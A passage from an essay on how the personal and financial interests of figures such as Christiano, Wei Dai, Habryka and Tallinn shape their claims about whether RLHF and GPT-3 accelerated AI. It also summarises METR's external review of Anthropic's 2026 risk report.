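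Christiano has less obvious reasons to defend the work. He left OpenAI in 2021, and he has given numerical estimates of his own influence, which others can dispute. But he still has an interest in defending it, because RLHF made him well known and, by the time of the October 2023 interview, he was on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which would eventually choose most of the company's board.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, mainly because he did not want to signal approval of its plans or take part in something he thought increased the risk. He also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company. Tallinn, who did invest, says it isn't obvious to him that the world would be better if he had declined, though a difference may still emerge.

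Critics usually have less money at stake, but they have other commitments. Ellen believes that nobody can keep an AGI under control for long, so he gives technical safety research little or no weight. If he is right, nothing the researchers learned could make up for speeding up AI. He acknowledges skipping many nuances and leaving out good things that Anthropic's staff have done. Habryka had argued for two years before ChatGPT that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI. ChatGPT's success seemed to prove him right, which gave him a reason to credit RLHF with as much of that success as possible.

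Admissions against a person's own interest are more informative than overall verdicts. Amodei gains nothing by writing that a leading company speeds up its field, and neither does Christiano by guessing that ChatGPT's publicity did more harm than good. A defender of the leading companies who concedes that GPT-3 shortened timelines is informative for the same reason.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also tested how well Anthropic judges itself, by comparing the company's public August report with a private version and other internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold, and that the public report had understated how much progress was accelerating. The reviewers were not completely independent,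 since AI companies give METR access and free use of their models, though it takes no payment for its work. The review supported Anthropic's overall conclusion more than the company's account of its own speed, which is the kind of fact most at issue in the argument over GPT-3 and RLHF.

A similar review of OpenAI's records from 2019 and 2020 could settle some of these disputes, such as how close the company came to building a smaller GPT-3 first. Reviewers would also need Google's and DeepMind's records to find out what would have happened elsewhere.
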